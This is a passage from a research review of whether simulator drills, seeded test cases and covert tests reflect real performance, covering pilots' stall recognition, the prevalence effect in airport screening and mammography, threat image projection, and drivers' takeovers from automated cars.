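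Landman and colleagues explain their results mainly by surprise. They suppose that people interpret what they see through a "frame", a structure in memory that links a type of situation to the relevant knowledge and procedures. A pilot who expects a stall has the right frame ready. One who expects an illusion must first notice that his frame does not fit and then find another, which takes effort and may fail. One participant said he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch". He remembered the practised response but needed a cue to retrieve it. In an ordinary drill, the announcement of the emergency provides that cue, but in live flight the pilot has to find it in the instruments and the movement of the aircraft.

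Pilots should find a real emergency harder to recognise when it looks unlike the one they practised. *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge* (Clewley and Nixon, 2020) compares this to the way people recognise a robin as a bird more readily than they recognise a penguin as one. Clewley and Nixon asked pilots at a European airline to rate how typical various problems were from 1 to 9. A minor fuel imbalance averaged 6.5 and a fuel leak only 1.9. For fuel problems, 46% of pilots named the simulator as their main source of knowledge and 6% named everyday flying, so a single standard exercise may supply much of what a pilot knows about a leak. The survey did not test whether pilots would miss a leak.

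Kinney's own experiments offer some support for the idea that recognition is the main difficulty. Students and general aviation pilots handled simulated engine failures and stalls, and performed worse when they did not expect them. An unexpected engine failure raised the pilots' heart rates and widened their pupils, which suggests startle. During the unexpected stall, their eye movements suggested that they had not recognised what was happening. Higher arousal was not associated with worse performance.

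Startle may still do harm. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports that pilots with stronger startle responses reacted more slowly to a secondary listening task during simulated emergencies. Both results could hold if startle briefly slows a pilot's thinking but the worst errors come from misreading the situation.

### Air France 447

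On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable data. The pilots had to fly by hand without knowing how fast they were going. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed and stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

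This accident shows that a trained crew can fail to recognise a stall even when they have minutes to do so. It also shows how an automatic system can return control at the worst moment, since the fault that disabled the autopilot deprived the pilots of the same information. But it does not show how often this happens, or how much of the failure was due to surprise. The final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, also attributed the accident partly to a lack of high-altitude training in manual flying and in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Because the crew lacked both a warning and the relevant practice, the effects of the two cannot be separated.

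The BEA also looked at 13 other crews, from five airlines, who had experienced similar airspeed failures. Clewley and Nixon report that at least nine had misdiagnosed the problem or not diagnosed it at all, and none appeared to have used the correct procedure. The crew of flight 447 were therefore probably not unusually poor at recognising the fault. The other crews survived, so failing to recognise the fault was not enough to cause a crash. Diarra and colleagues note that surprises are quite frequent in aviation and most have no consequences for the flight.

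CAA New Zealand (2017), the country's aviation regulator, quotes a specialist, Dr Martin, who argues that failures are now so rare that pilots don't expect them. A critical event therefore surprises pilots more than it would have some decades ago, when things routinely went wrong. If he is right, more reliable aircraft will widen the gap between how pilots respond in the simulator and in the cockpit unless training changes too.

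### Making training less predictable

Another stall had already put pressure on American regulators. In February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people, after the captain responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls. Kinney considers this consistent with an instinctive reaction to startle. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* instead points to older training exercises, in which pilots recovered at the first sign of a stall and tried to maintain level flight. If that is right, the captain was doing what he had learned, and making the same drill more surprising would not have helped him.

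The US National Transportation Safety Board called for training in fully developed, unexpected stalls in which the autopilot disconnects. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, new rules required training in full stalls by March 2019, and simulators had to model an aircraft's behaviour in a stall more accurately to qualify for it. American and European regulators also recommended including startle and surprise in recovery training, and the International Civil Aviation Organization advised varying the type and timing of events. These measures address different problems, because an instructor who announces a stall, however realistic, learns little about whether the pilot would have recognised it.

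The best evidence that unpredictable practice helps comes from a Dutch experiment in 2018. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which handled differently from their usual jets. When one engine fails, the other pushes the aircraft to one side, and below a certain speed the pilot cannot correct for this. Ten pilots practised engine and rudder failures in repeated blocks, knowing what would fail. The other ten practised the same kinds of failure in mixed order, with varied timing and wind, and at first knew only that something would go wrong.

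In a later surprise test, the right engine lost much of its power during take-off and the rudder then became far less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. During practice, however, the unpredictable group had generally taken longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who graded the groups on that session could easily have judged the predictable group better prepared.

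The two groups did about equally well in another surprise test, in which the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a fault neither group had practised. Unpredictable practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. The tests also took place soon after about half an hour of practice, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

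A larger study by Gillen, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, tested 40 two-pilot crews in two simulated emergencies, one at low altitude and one at high altitude. Crews trained to handle startle did equally well in both, which Gillen took as a sign that the training was broadly effective. In the high-altitude emergency, success depended most on identifying the problem.

### Surprise in a simulator

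A surprised pilot in a simulator still knows that it is a simulator. Landman and colleagues' participants reported little more anxiety in the unannounced stall than in the announced one, and the researchers suggest the event may not have been threatening enough. They warn that severe stress in a real emergency could impair recovery, especially if the pilot must also work out what is happening. The participants had also practised stalls with an instructor minutes earlier, whereas a pilot in live flight may not have practised one for months. Both differences suggest that the experiment understates the effect of surprise in the air.

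Other differences between the experiment and airline flying could make it an overstatement. Each participant flew alone, while an airliner has a second pilot who may notice the mistake. Some participants said they left "performance mode" because they believed a new phase of the experiment had begun, and a pilot responsible for passengers may not relax as they did. Researchers cannot check this by stalling an airliner full of passengers without warning the crew, but they can use seeded events to test someone who oversees an AI agent.

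## Screeners and radiologists looking for rare targets

An airport screener decides whether X-ray images of baggage show a weapon or a bomb, and someone searches any bag she flags. A radiologist reading screening mammograms (breast X-rays of women without symptoms) decides which women to call back for more tests. Both jobs consist almost entirely of the monitoring that an overseer does, although neither involves checking a machine's decisions.

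Image screening also lets researchers compare how people handle the same X-ray image in a laboratory session and in a day's real work, knowing in advance what the image contains. Nuclear and aviation researchers could not make that comparison; nobody can make a real reactor leak to match a simulated one. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays on the screen until the person moves on, so a radiologist who misses a tumour had as long as she wanted to look for it. Participants watching Mackworth's clock had only a moment to see each skip.

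### Rare targets in the laboratory

In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search images that roughly resembled baggage X-rays. When half of the images contained a target, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets. They missed 16% when 10% of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013). False alarms were negligible.

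Wolfe describes a more realistic version in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. Both conditions used the same kinds of threat, but one spread them over far more bags, for example 20 threats among 1,000 bags instead of 20 among 40. Volunteers missed about 20% of the threats when they were common and about 40% when they were rare. The signal detection model predicts this increase, which is called the prevalence effect.

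Trained people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2013, Wolfe and other colleagues published a study of newly trained American airport screeners, who searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. They had a job at stake, so the effect is not limited to bored volunteers.

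Real threats are much rarer than 1%, and laboratories can't easily test rates that low because each participant would have to search thousands of empty images. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* instead used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage. Across millions of trials, each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered its detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and players did extremely badly on the rarest items.

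The game varied how often particular items appeared. A particular item can be very rare even when threats in general are fairly common. In mammography, about 0.5% of cases contain a cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show one particular sign of it, architectural distortion. If professionals behave like the players, a drill full of ordinary handguns would do little to prepare a screener for a type of bomb she has never seen. The players were untrained and lost nothing by missing a bomb, so their detection rates are a poor guide to those of professionals.

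### Slips of the hand

Someone who has pressed "no target" 50 times in a row may press it again just before realising that she has seen one. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff argued that many of the misses in these experiments were slips of this kind. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, food, clothing and birds. Each person searched 1,400 displays in about 80 minutes, and half the participants had an extra key that reversed their previous answer.

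| Prevalence | Misses without the key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When participants had a key for correcting their answers, misses no longer rose significantly as targets became rarer. About 94% of the corrections turned a miss into a hit. Participants without the key also slowed down immediately after missing a rare target, although nobody had told them about the mistake, which suggests that they sometimes knew they had made one.

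The error rates alone would not have revealed this. For the group without the key, the signal detection formula gives a *d′* of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, as expected if people had only adopted a stricter threshold. But a habit of pressing "absent" too quickly produces the same pattern, because it also lowers both hits and false alarms. The calculation rests on only a handful of false alarms at each prevalence, but it shows why a drop in hits with a constant *d′* is weak evidence of deliberate caution.

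Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They found that when people searched more complex images, such as simulated baggage, letting them correct their answers did not remove the prevalence effect. In an earlier experiment, Wolfe's group had penalised people for answering too fast, which slowed them down, but they still missed rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that these people might simply have waited before starting to search.

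Eye tracking gives better evidence that slips are only part of the explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. A screener who never looked at the gun cannot correct the miss. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, also quotes an experiment in which 98% of the bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms but didn't answer "present" any faster, so haste cannot explain those errors.

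Slips probably account for much of the effect in quick, easy searches, but less of it in hard ones. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips mattered in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image and sees fewer than 100 a day. They inferred that rarity might matter little there too, and cited a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. However, that study's measure of accuracy did not depend on where a reader sets her threshold. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, as they would if the threshold had moved.

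### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

The closest comparison of a drill with live supervision comes from a hospital in Boston. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, collected 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Radiologists had missed some of the cancers, which another screening found a year or two later. The women without cancer had shown no sign of it for at least two more years.

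Over nine months, the researchers slipped these cases, with invented names and records, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Each case went to only one radiologist. This raised cancer prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%, still low enough to feel normal. A radiologist learned that a case was artificial only if she tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported recognising one before that.

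Nine months after the last insertion, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours. They knew that they were in a study and that no patient was waiting for the result.

| | Clinic | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms among healthy cases | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Of the 15 cancers that the clinic missed, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the radiologists could see these cancers under some conditions. The 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate, because the researchers picked the cases for the experiment.

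A stricter threshold in the clinic may not explain the whole difference. *d′* was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If only the threshold had changed, a miss rate of 30% would have come with a false alarm rate of about 10%, half of what Evans and colleagues recorded. The radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue during an ordinary working day, as well as more reluctant to report them. This is only weak evidence, because the difference in false alarms amounts to five of the 50 healthy cases.

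The laboratory also differed from the clinic in ways other than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because radiologists should try harder for real patients than for a study. But the laboratory may have caused hypervigilance, as the anaesthesia simulator did. Laboratory readers can also recall a woman without frightening her or using up an appointment. Both would make radiologists catch more cancers in the laboratory even if prevalence were the same.

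The researchers could not settle this by changing the prevalence in either setting. The radiologists would have noticed immediately if it had risen even to 10% in the clinic, and lowering it to 1% in the laboratory would have required thousands of healthy mammograms. The radiologists had also agreed to take part and knew that test cases might arrive, so they may have performed slightly better in the clinic than they would have without the study.

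### Radiologists who did better in the clinic

Five years earlier, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The "laboratory" effect*. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. Both sets contained more abnormal cases than usual. The researchers compared the radiologists' decisions about whom to recall in the clinic with those in the laboratory. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic, and they also differed less from one another there.

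Evans and colleagues reported misses and false alarms separately, and their main finding concerns misses. Gur and colleagues judged each radiologist on both kinds of error together, using the share of cancers she recalled and the share of healthy women she correctly cleared. Whether a reader with a stricter threshold has improved overall therefore depends on how much weight each kind of error gets.

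Evans's own results can favor either the clinic or the laboratory, depending on how errors are counted. If radiologists screened 1,000 women, four of whom had cancer, the clinic error rates in the table above would lead them to miss 1.2 cancers on average and needlessly recall 199 women. At the laboratory rates, they would miss about 0.5 cancers and needlessly recall 269 women. The laboratory performance is better if only misses matter, but the clinic performance involves about 70 fewer errors in total. The rates come from selected cases, so the example shows only how the ranking can reverse.

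This explains part of the disagreement at most. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) report in *Screening Mammography* that the hit rate in Gur's study was also higher in the clinic, which a stricter threshold could not produce. They point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. The two settings therefore differed in the tools available as well as in whether real patients were involved.

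Soh and colleagues tried to keep the available information the same in the tests as in the clinic. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 of their own past cases, and they scored higher in the tests on an overall measure of accuracy. Only four of 15 comparisons were statistically significant, but all four favored the tests. Agreement with the original reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about the same when readers took the test at their usual workstation (0.72) as in a laboratory (0.73). When a separate group read one set twice under identical conditions, agreement between the two readings was only 0.77.

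The choice of cases probably exaggerated the improvement. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader ten cancers she had caught in the clinic and ten she had missed, which set her clinical hit rate for these cases at about 50%. Some of the misses must have been bad luck, so she would probably find a few of those cancers on a second reading even if nothing else had changed. A test built mainly from cancers the readers had caught would favour the clinic for the same reason. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their cases before either reading.

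The Boston experiment is therefore the better evidence on misses, and it suggests that a concentrated test overstates how many cancers radiologists catch in routine work. Unlike experienced nuclear operators, who varied less in the simulator than in the plant, the radiologists in Gur's study varied less at work than in the laboratory. One possible reason is that clinics monitor how many women each radiologist recalls. Australian standards, for example, limit recalls to 10% for first screenings and 5% for later ones. Radiologists in a laboratory have no such limit and may follow their own inclinations, so a test could make them look more different from one another than they are in practice.

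### Fictitious threats in real baggage

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to check the quality of their readers' work. Airports already do this with threat image projection (TIP). Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about people who monitor radar or inspect factory goods.

Threat image projection (TIP) software holds a library of X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. It adds one of these images, at a random position, to the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows her whether the threat was fictitious. If it was, she examines the X-ray again without the added image; otherwise, someone searches the bag. The system also alerts her when she misses a fictitious threat, and it records her hit rate.

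The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on that rate. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) describes TIP in *Threat Image Projection* as a way to keep officers attentive as well as to evaluate them. Screeners know the system is testing them but don't know which bags are tests, so any threat on the monitor might be real.

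TIP also lets researchers measure vigilance during live work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of TIP data from airport checkpoints in which detection fell after ten minutes under high workload. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that period.

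One missed image is weak evidence about a screener, because some bags are much harder than others. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues worked out how many images it takes to judge a screener fairly. They used almost 1.2 million responses to fictitious threats, collected over four years from 728 screeners at a European airport. They split each screener's responses into two halves and checked how closely the hit rates agreed.

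They were estimating reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people instead of from luck. A score with reliability *r* becomes more reliable if it covers *k* times as many images:

new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough first impression. Doubling the number of images would raise reliability to 2 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.7), or about 0.82. When a score affects someone's job, the usual advice is to reach at least 0.8 and preferably 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images in the first half-year and would have taken 728 in the last, more than any screener saw in that half-year.

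The requirement rose because the average hit rate had climbed until most screeners scored close to the maximum, which made it hard to distinguish between them. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had come to recognise the pictures in the library. An organisation that relies on artificial faults has to keep replacing the easy ones.

### Whether the insertions raise real detection

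TIP should help in theory, because it makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. But there is little direct evidence that it helps them catch more real threats. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the software added threats to 2.9% of images, and laboratory volunteers still miss many targets at about that prevalence. The feedback can also mislead a screener who sees something odd, presses the button and learns that no fictitious threat is present, because she may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

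Screeners may also learn to spot the fakes. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners search a sample of images from a working TIP system. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, such as a bomb askew in a tray of neatly aligned items. These threats were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing the flaw would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

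The choice of bags had a larger effect. TIP often puts threats into nearly empty trays, where they are easy to see, while a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. They conclude that TIP scores overstate how well screeners would detect real threats.

Other remedies have mostly failed in the laboratory. Wolfe's group tried seven, including making people search in pairs, forcing them to slow down and adding common targets alongside the rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that only one increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were frequent and people got feedback on each answer. False alarms rose too, so the bursts probably made people more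 willing to report a target rather than better at spotting one. In the 2013 study, newly trained airport screeners also found more rare threats after such a burst.

Madhavan and colleagues trained students on luggage images with weapons in 20%, 50% or 100% of them, then tested all the students with weapons in 20%. When the test used weapons the students had not seen, those trained at 100% caught more of them but raised false alarms on 42% of the harmless bags, compared with 2% for those trained at 20%. In another experiment, all groups saw the same total number of weapons during training. The students trained at 100% no longer caught more weapons, but they still raised more false alarms. Earlier vigilance experiments had found that practice with frequent signals improves later performance, and these results suggest that some of that benefit comes from seeing more examples.

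A prevalence of 20% is also far higher than at any airport, so these experiments can't show how long a burst of practice would help a working screener. More false alarms may still be acceptable. An unnecessary bag search takes a few minutes, while an unnecessary recall after a mammogram can mean days of worry and possibly a biopsy. A burst before each session may therefore suit an airport better than a breast clinic.

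### Covert tests at checkpoints

In a covert test, someone posing as a passenger tries to carry a prohibited item through security. A screener who doesn't know about this drill behaves as she would in live supervision. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' TIP scores with 1,184 covert tests of X-ray inspection at the same airport. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests, lower than their hit rate on fictitious threats.

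TIP scores nevertheless predicted who would do well on covert tests. A screener's odds of passing were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in her TIP score, enough to raise a 79% chance of passing to about 85%. In 2017, Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate correlation between the two measures in one data set and none in another. A TIP score is more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real bombs they would find.

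Covert test results also depend heavily on how hard the testers make the tests. The airport assigned each test one of three difficulty levels. For a screener with an average TIP score looking for a gun, Buser's model implies a pass rate of about 82% at the easiest level and 35% at the hardest, with the same checkpoint and machine. An airport could therefore raise its pass rate substantially by hiding the guns less carefully, even if its screeners got no better.

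American covert tests have produced much worse results. In 2015, undercover Department of Homeland Security teams got mock weapons or explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials cited by ABC News (reported in Common Dreams, 2015). Fortune (2017) put the failure rate in a later round at around 80%, again citing an unnamed source. The detailed results are classified, but the department's inspector general testified in 2015 that the testers were auditors with no special training and that the results were "disappointing and troubling" (DHS OIG, 2015, covering tests at eight airports).

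The tests behind the 95% figure covered the whole checkpoint, though some researchers quote it as the miss rate of baggage screeners. Fortune attributes the later failures to screeners, equipment and procedures. In one of the 2015 tests, a tester set off the metal detector, and the officer who then patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The officer already had reason to look for something because of the alarm, so rarity is a poor explanation for that failure. Comparing the American figures with the European 79% doesn't show who reads X-ray images better.

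Covert tests can also overstate screeners' performance. In a programme run by the TSA itself, government employees carry inert bombs and other test items through their local checkpoints. In 2015, the agency found that earlier results from one of its two covert programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably higher than officers' actual performance, according to a report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, quoted in HSToday. Familiar testers could cause such an error, because a screener who recognises a passenger as a colleague from another terminal knows to look for a test item.

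## Drivers asked to take over in simulators, on test tracks and on roads

A driver whose car can steer and brake by itself is an overseer for at least part of the journey. In assisted driving, the car controls its speed and steering, but the driver must watch the road at all times and correct any error. In automated driving, the system is fully responsible for the driving while it is on. The driver may read or play a game, and has to resume control only after a take-over request, a signal that the car is approaching a situation it can't handle.

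Engineers usually call assisted driving Level 2 and automated driving Level 3, although definitions vary. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) remark in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* that the choice of label can depend on who accepts responsibility, with no noticeable difference in technology. The distinction still matters a great deal to drivers, who must detect errors in assisted driving but only manage a handover in automated driving. Researchers have mostly studied the handover.

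### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, the participant travels along a simulated motorway at about 120 km/h. She switches on the automated driving and turns to a side task, such as a game on a tablet. Later, stationary vehicles appear in her lane and the car issues a take-over request. She has to look up, find the wheel and pedals, work out what is wrong, and brake or change lanes before she reaches the vehicles.

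Researchers measure take-over time from the request to take over until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button to switch off the automation. The time budget runs from the request until the car would hit an obstacle. *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (De Winter, Stanton and Eisma, 2021) traces this experimental design to a 2013 paper by Gold and colleagues, who gave drivers 5 or 7 seconds. Seven seconds has since become the most common budget.

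*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) cites a review of 129 studies in which take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 take-overs during manufacturers' field tests in California, they ranged only from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

Some of this variation comes from how much warning the experimenters gave, because drivers who have more time usually take it. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) describes a study in which drivers took 4.3 seconds on average after a 2-second warning, but 8.7 seconds in one event and 6.8 in another after a 30-second warning. Take-over times are therefore a poor measure of how fast a person can respond. A fast response is also not necessarily a good one. Gold's drivers responded sooner with 5 seconds' warning than with 7, but they also braked harshly, changed lanes abruptly and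 made unnecessary stops.

The type of simulator may matter too. In the 36 simulator studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed, simpler experiments without side tasks, run in low-fidelity simulators, tended to report shorter take-over times and fewer crashes. Because simple tasks and low-fidelity simulators occurred together, the review can't separate their effects. Only eight of the studies reported a crash rate.

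### The Delft critique

De Winter and Eisma of Delft University of Technology and Stanton of the University of Southampton had all run take-over experiments themselves before they concluded that most such research bears little resemblance to real automated driving. Of the 129 studies in the review, 96% used a simulator, but the researchers criticize what happens in the simulator as much as the simulator itself.

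De Winter and colleagues doubt that a car's sensors could reliably recognise an obstacle early enough to give the driver 7 seconds to take over. At 120 km/h, a car covers 33.3 metres per second, so it would have to recognise the obstacle from 33.3 × 7 ≈ 233 metres away. If it could, it ought to be able to brake or steer around the obstacle itself, and it is unclear why it would hand a potentially lethal situation to someone who is playing a game.

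They also object that the experiments nearly always ask the driver to take over. In the review, 93% of take-over times followed such a request. In several crashes of Teslas using Autopilot, the car made no request because it had not detected the hazard. Announcing an obstacle removes the hardest part of the overseer's task, which is noticing the problem, just as announcing a stall does in a flight simulator.

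The sessions were also short, averaging 51 minutes with a median of 36, and often included several take-overs, so participants had little opportunity to become drowsy or complacent. In 1999, a critic of one simulator study argued that there was no reason to assume its participants were as alert, or as drowsy, as drivers on a real automated motorway would be.

De Winter and colleagues suspect that researchers keep using the design because it is convenient. Giving drivers 5 to 7 seconds to take over makes the manoeuvre exciting but manageable. With less time, some participants would crash and leave awkward data, and with more, their response times would vary too much to compare easily. The results also repeat much older findings. In the 1920s researchers were already measuring how quickly drivers brake, and by the 1930s they knew that distraction slows people down.

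Other researchers replied that take-over studies also record eye movements, steering quality and other measures, and test many kinds of display and traffic. De Winter and colleagues answer that most of these variations keep the same unrealistic situation. That seems fair for sudden obstacles on a motorway. The argument is weaker where a car can detect something but can't determine how to respond, as might happen with cones that redirect traffic across a lane marking. It hardly applies to planned handovers, such as at a motorway exit on the car's map, for which De Winter and colleagues suggest time budgets of 20 seconds or more. Liang still relies on a simulator, but limits her work to low-urgency handovers that the car can predict, and notes that Mercedes-Benz gives its customers ten seconds to take over.

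### The same request in a simulator and a Tesla

Eriksson directly compared drivers in a simulator with drivers on the road, and also published the work with Banks and Stanton in 2017. In the simulator, 26 people drove along a motorway at 70 mph. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a recorded voice and a symbol on the instrument panel prompted them to resume control or hand it back to the car. Another 12 people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on two English motorways, the M40 and M42. A tablet beside the instrument panel gave them the same messages.

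| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to resume control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Longest time to resume control | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Median time to hand control to the car | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

The road drivers resumed control about a second and a half faster than the simulator participants. Experienced nuclear operators showed the opposite pattern. Eriksson thinks the sense of real risk on the road explains most of the difference. However, the simulator participants had to find a button on a central touch screen, while the Tesla drivers could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk beside it. The Tesla drivers also had extra training for insurance purposes.

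To see whether the simulator was still a useful guide, Eriksson matched 12 of its participants with the 12 road drivers by sex, age and driving experience. He sorted each group's response times from shortest to longest, then paired the shortest simulator time with the shortest road time, and so on down the lists. The correlation between the paired times was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. He concluded that the simulator had relative validity, meaning that it reproduced the direction or relative size of effects, but lacked absolute validity because it did not give the same times as the road.

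This correlation is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Two sorted lists can only rise, so they correlate strongly even when they come from quite different distributions. In a flat distribution, for example, every value between two limits is equally likely, which looks nothing like a bell curve. Yet if someone drew a large sample from each and sorted both, the expected correlation would be about

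√(3/π) ≈ 0.98

A figure of 0.97 therefore does not even show that the two sets of times had the same shape. It also provides no information about individuals, because sorting discards who produced which time. A driver who is slow in the simulator might be quick on the road. Eriksson compared the matched pairs' ratings of how demanding the drive had been, without sorting them, and found essentially no correlation.

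To establish relative validity, researchers would need to look for the same effect in both settings. Reading a magazine, for instance, raised the median time to resume control in the simulator from about 4.6 to 6.1 seconds, but the road drivers had no such task. Going by the medians, simulator participants took longer to resume control than to give it up, whereas road drivers took a tenth of a second less. The road drivers' difference may well be due to chance, but it doesn't support the claim of relative validity.

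The main limitation of Eriksson's comparison is that no emergency occurred in either setting. He told the drivers to respond only when they felt it was safe, and a safety driver sat beside them in the Tesla. The comparison is useful for planning routine handovers because it suggests that a few people will take many times longer than the median, whether in a simulator or on the road. It can't show whether someone who avoids a crash in a simulator would avoid one on a motorway.

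### Time to get ready

Emergencies are too dangerous to stage on public roads, but researchers can stage milder ones on a test track. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports a series of such experiments from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The experiments used a Volvo with a second steering wheel and pedals hidden in the back, where a trained driver secretly controlled the car in place of the automation. The participants were all Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving.

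In an experiment reported in *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 people followed another car around a test track at up to 70 km/h. They first drove by hand through a lane of cones that imitated road works. They met the cones again after 4.5 minutes and after 14 minutes of automated driving, during which they played a game on a tablet. Both times, the take-over request came 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone, while the car in front still hid the road works.

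Earlier simulator studies had found serious after-effects of automation, including late responses and violent swerves, but the after-effects on the track were mild. Nobody hit a cone, and drivers began steering slightly earlier after automation than when driving by hand. Their peak accelerations were about 1.2 to 1.3 times as high as in manual driving. In one simulator study, sideways acceleration was 1.7 times as high, and in another, average accelerations were two to three times as high.

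The longer period of automation raised the average take-over time from 2.9 to 3.5 seconds. Most of this increase came from four drivers who did not hold down two buttons for long enough and had to try again. A drill straight after the briefing might not have revealed this problem, since everyone used the buttons correctly after the shorter period.

Pipkorn offers two explanations for the milder after-effects. The first is that drivers on a track feel the car's real motion and see a real road. The second is the timing of the request. In most simulator studies, the request and the obstacle appear together, so a participant has to put down the tablet, find the wheel and switch off the automation before she can respond. Someone already driving by hand can respond at once. If both first see an obstacle 7 seconds away, and the participant needs 3 seconds to get ready, she has 4 seconds left to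 avoid it. Researchers may then attribute her late swerve to lost awareness when much of the delay was the time she needed to get ready.

On the track, the request came early enough for most drivers to get ready before they could see the cones. This timing probably explains a good part of the difference, but Pipkorn and colleagues can't separate its effect from that of the setting, because they changed both. They recommend running the same protocol in a simulator and on a track.

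Their drivers also had advantages that few drivers would have in traffic. They had already practised with the cones, and they were travelling much more slowly than the usual simulated 120 km/h. With only 17 drivers, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no crashes even if 16% of such drivers would crash.

### Attentive drivers who did not act

Drivers did much worse on the track when nobody asked them to take over. Pipkorn describes an experiment that Victor and colleagues first reported in 2018 and that she and others analysed further in 2021. The 76 participants spent 30 minutes supervising assisted driving that worked almost perfectly. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing a stuffed rubbish bag or an inflatable car in the road. The assistance did not warn the drivers or try to avoid the object, and 28% of the drivers hit it.

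Pipkorn found that the drivers' eyes were mostly on the road during the event, and all but one driver showed surprise. Some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and others did so too late. Drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel throughout steered no earlier than the rest.

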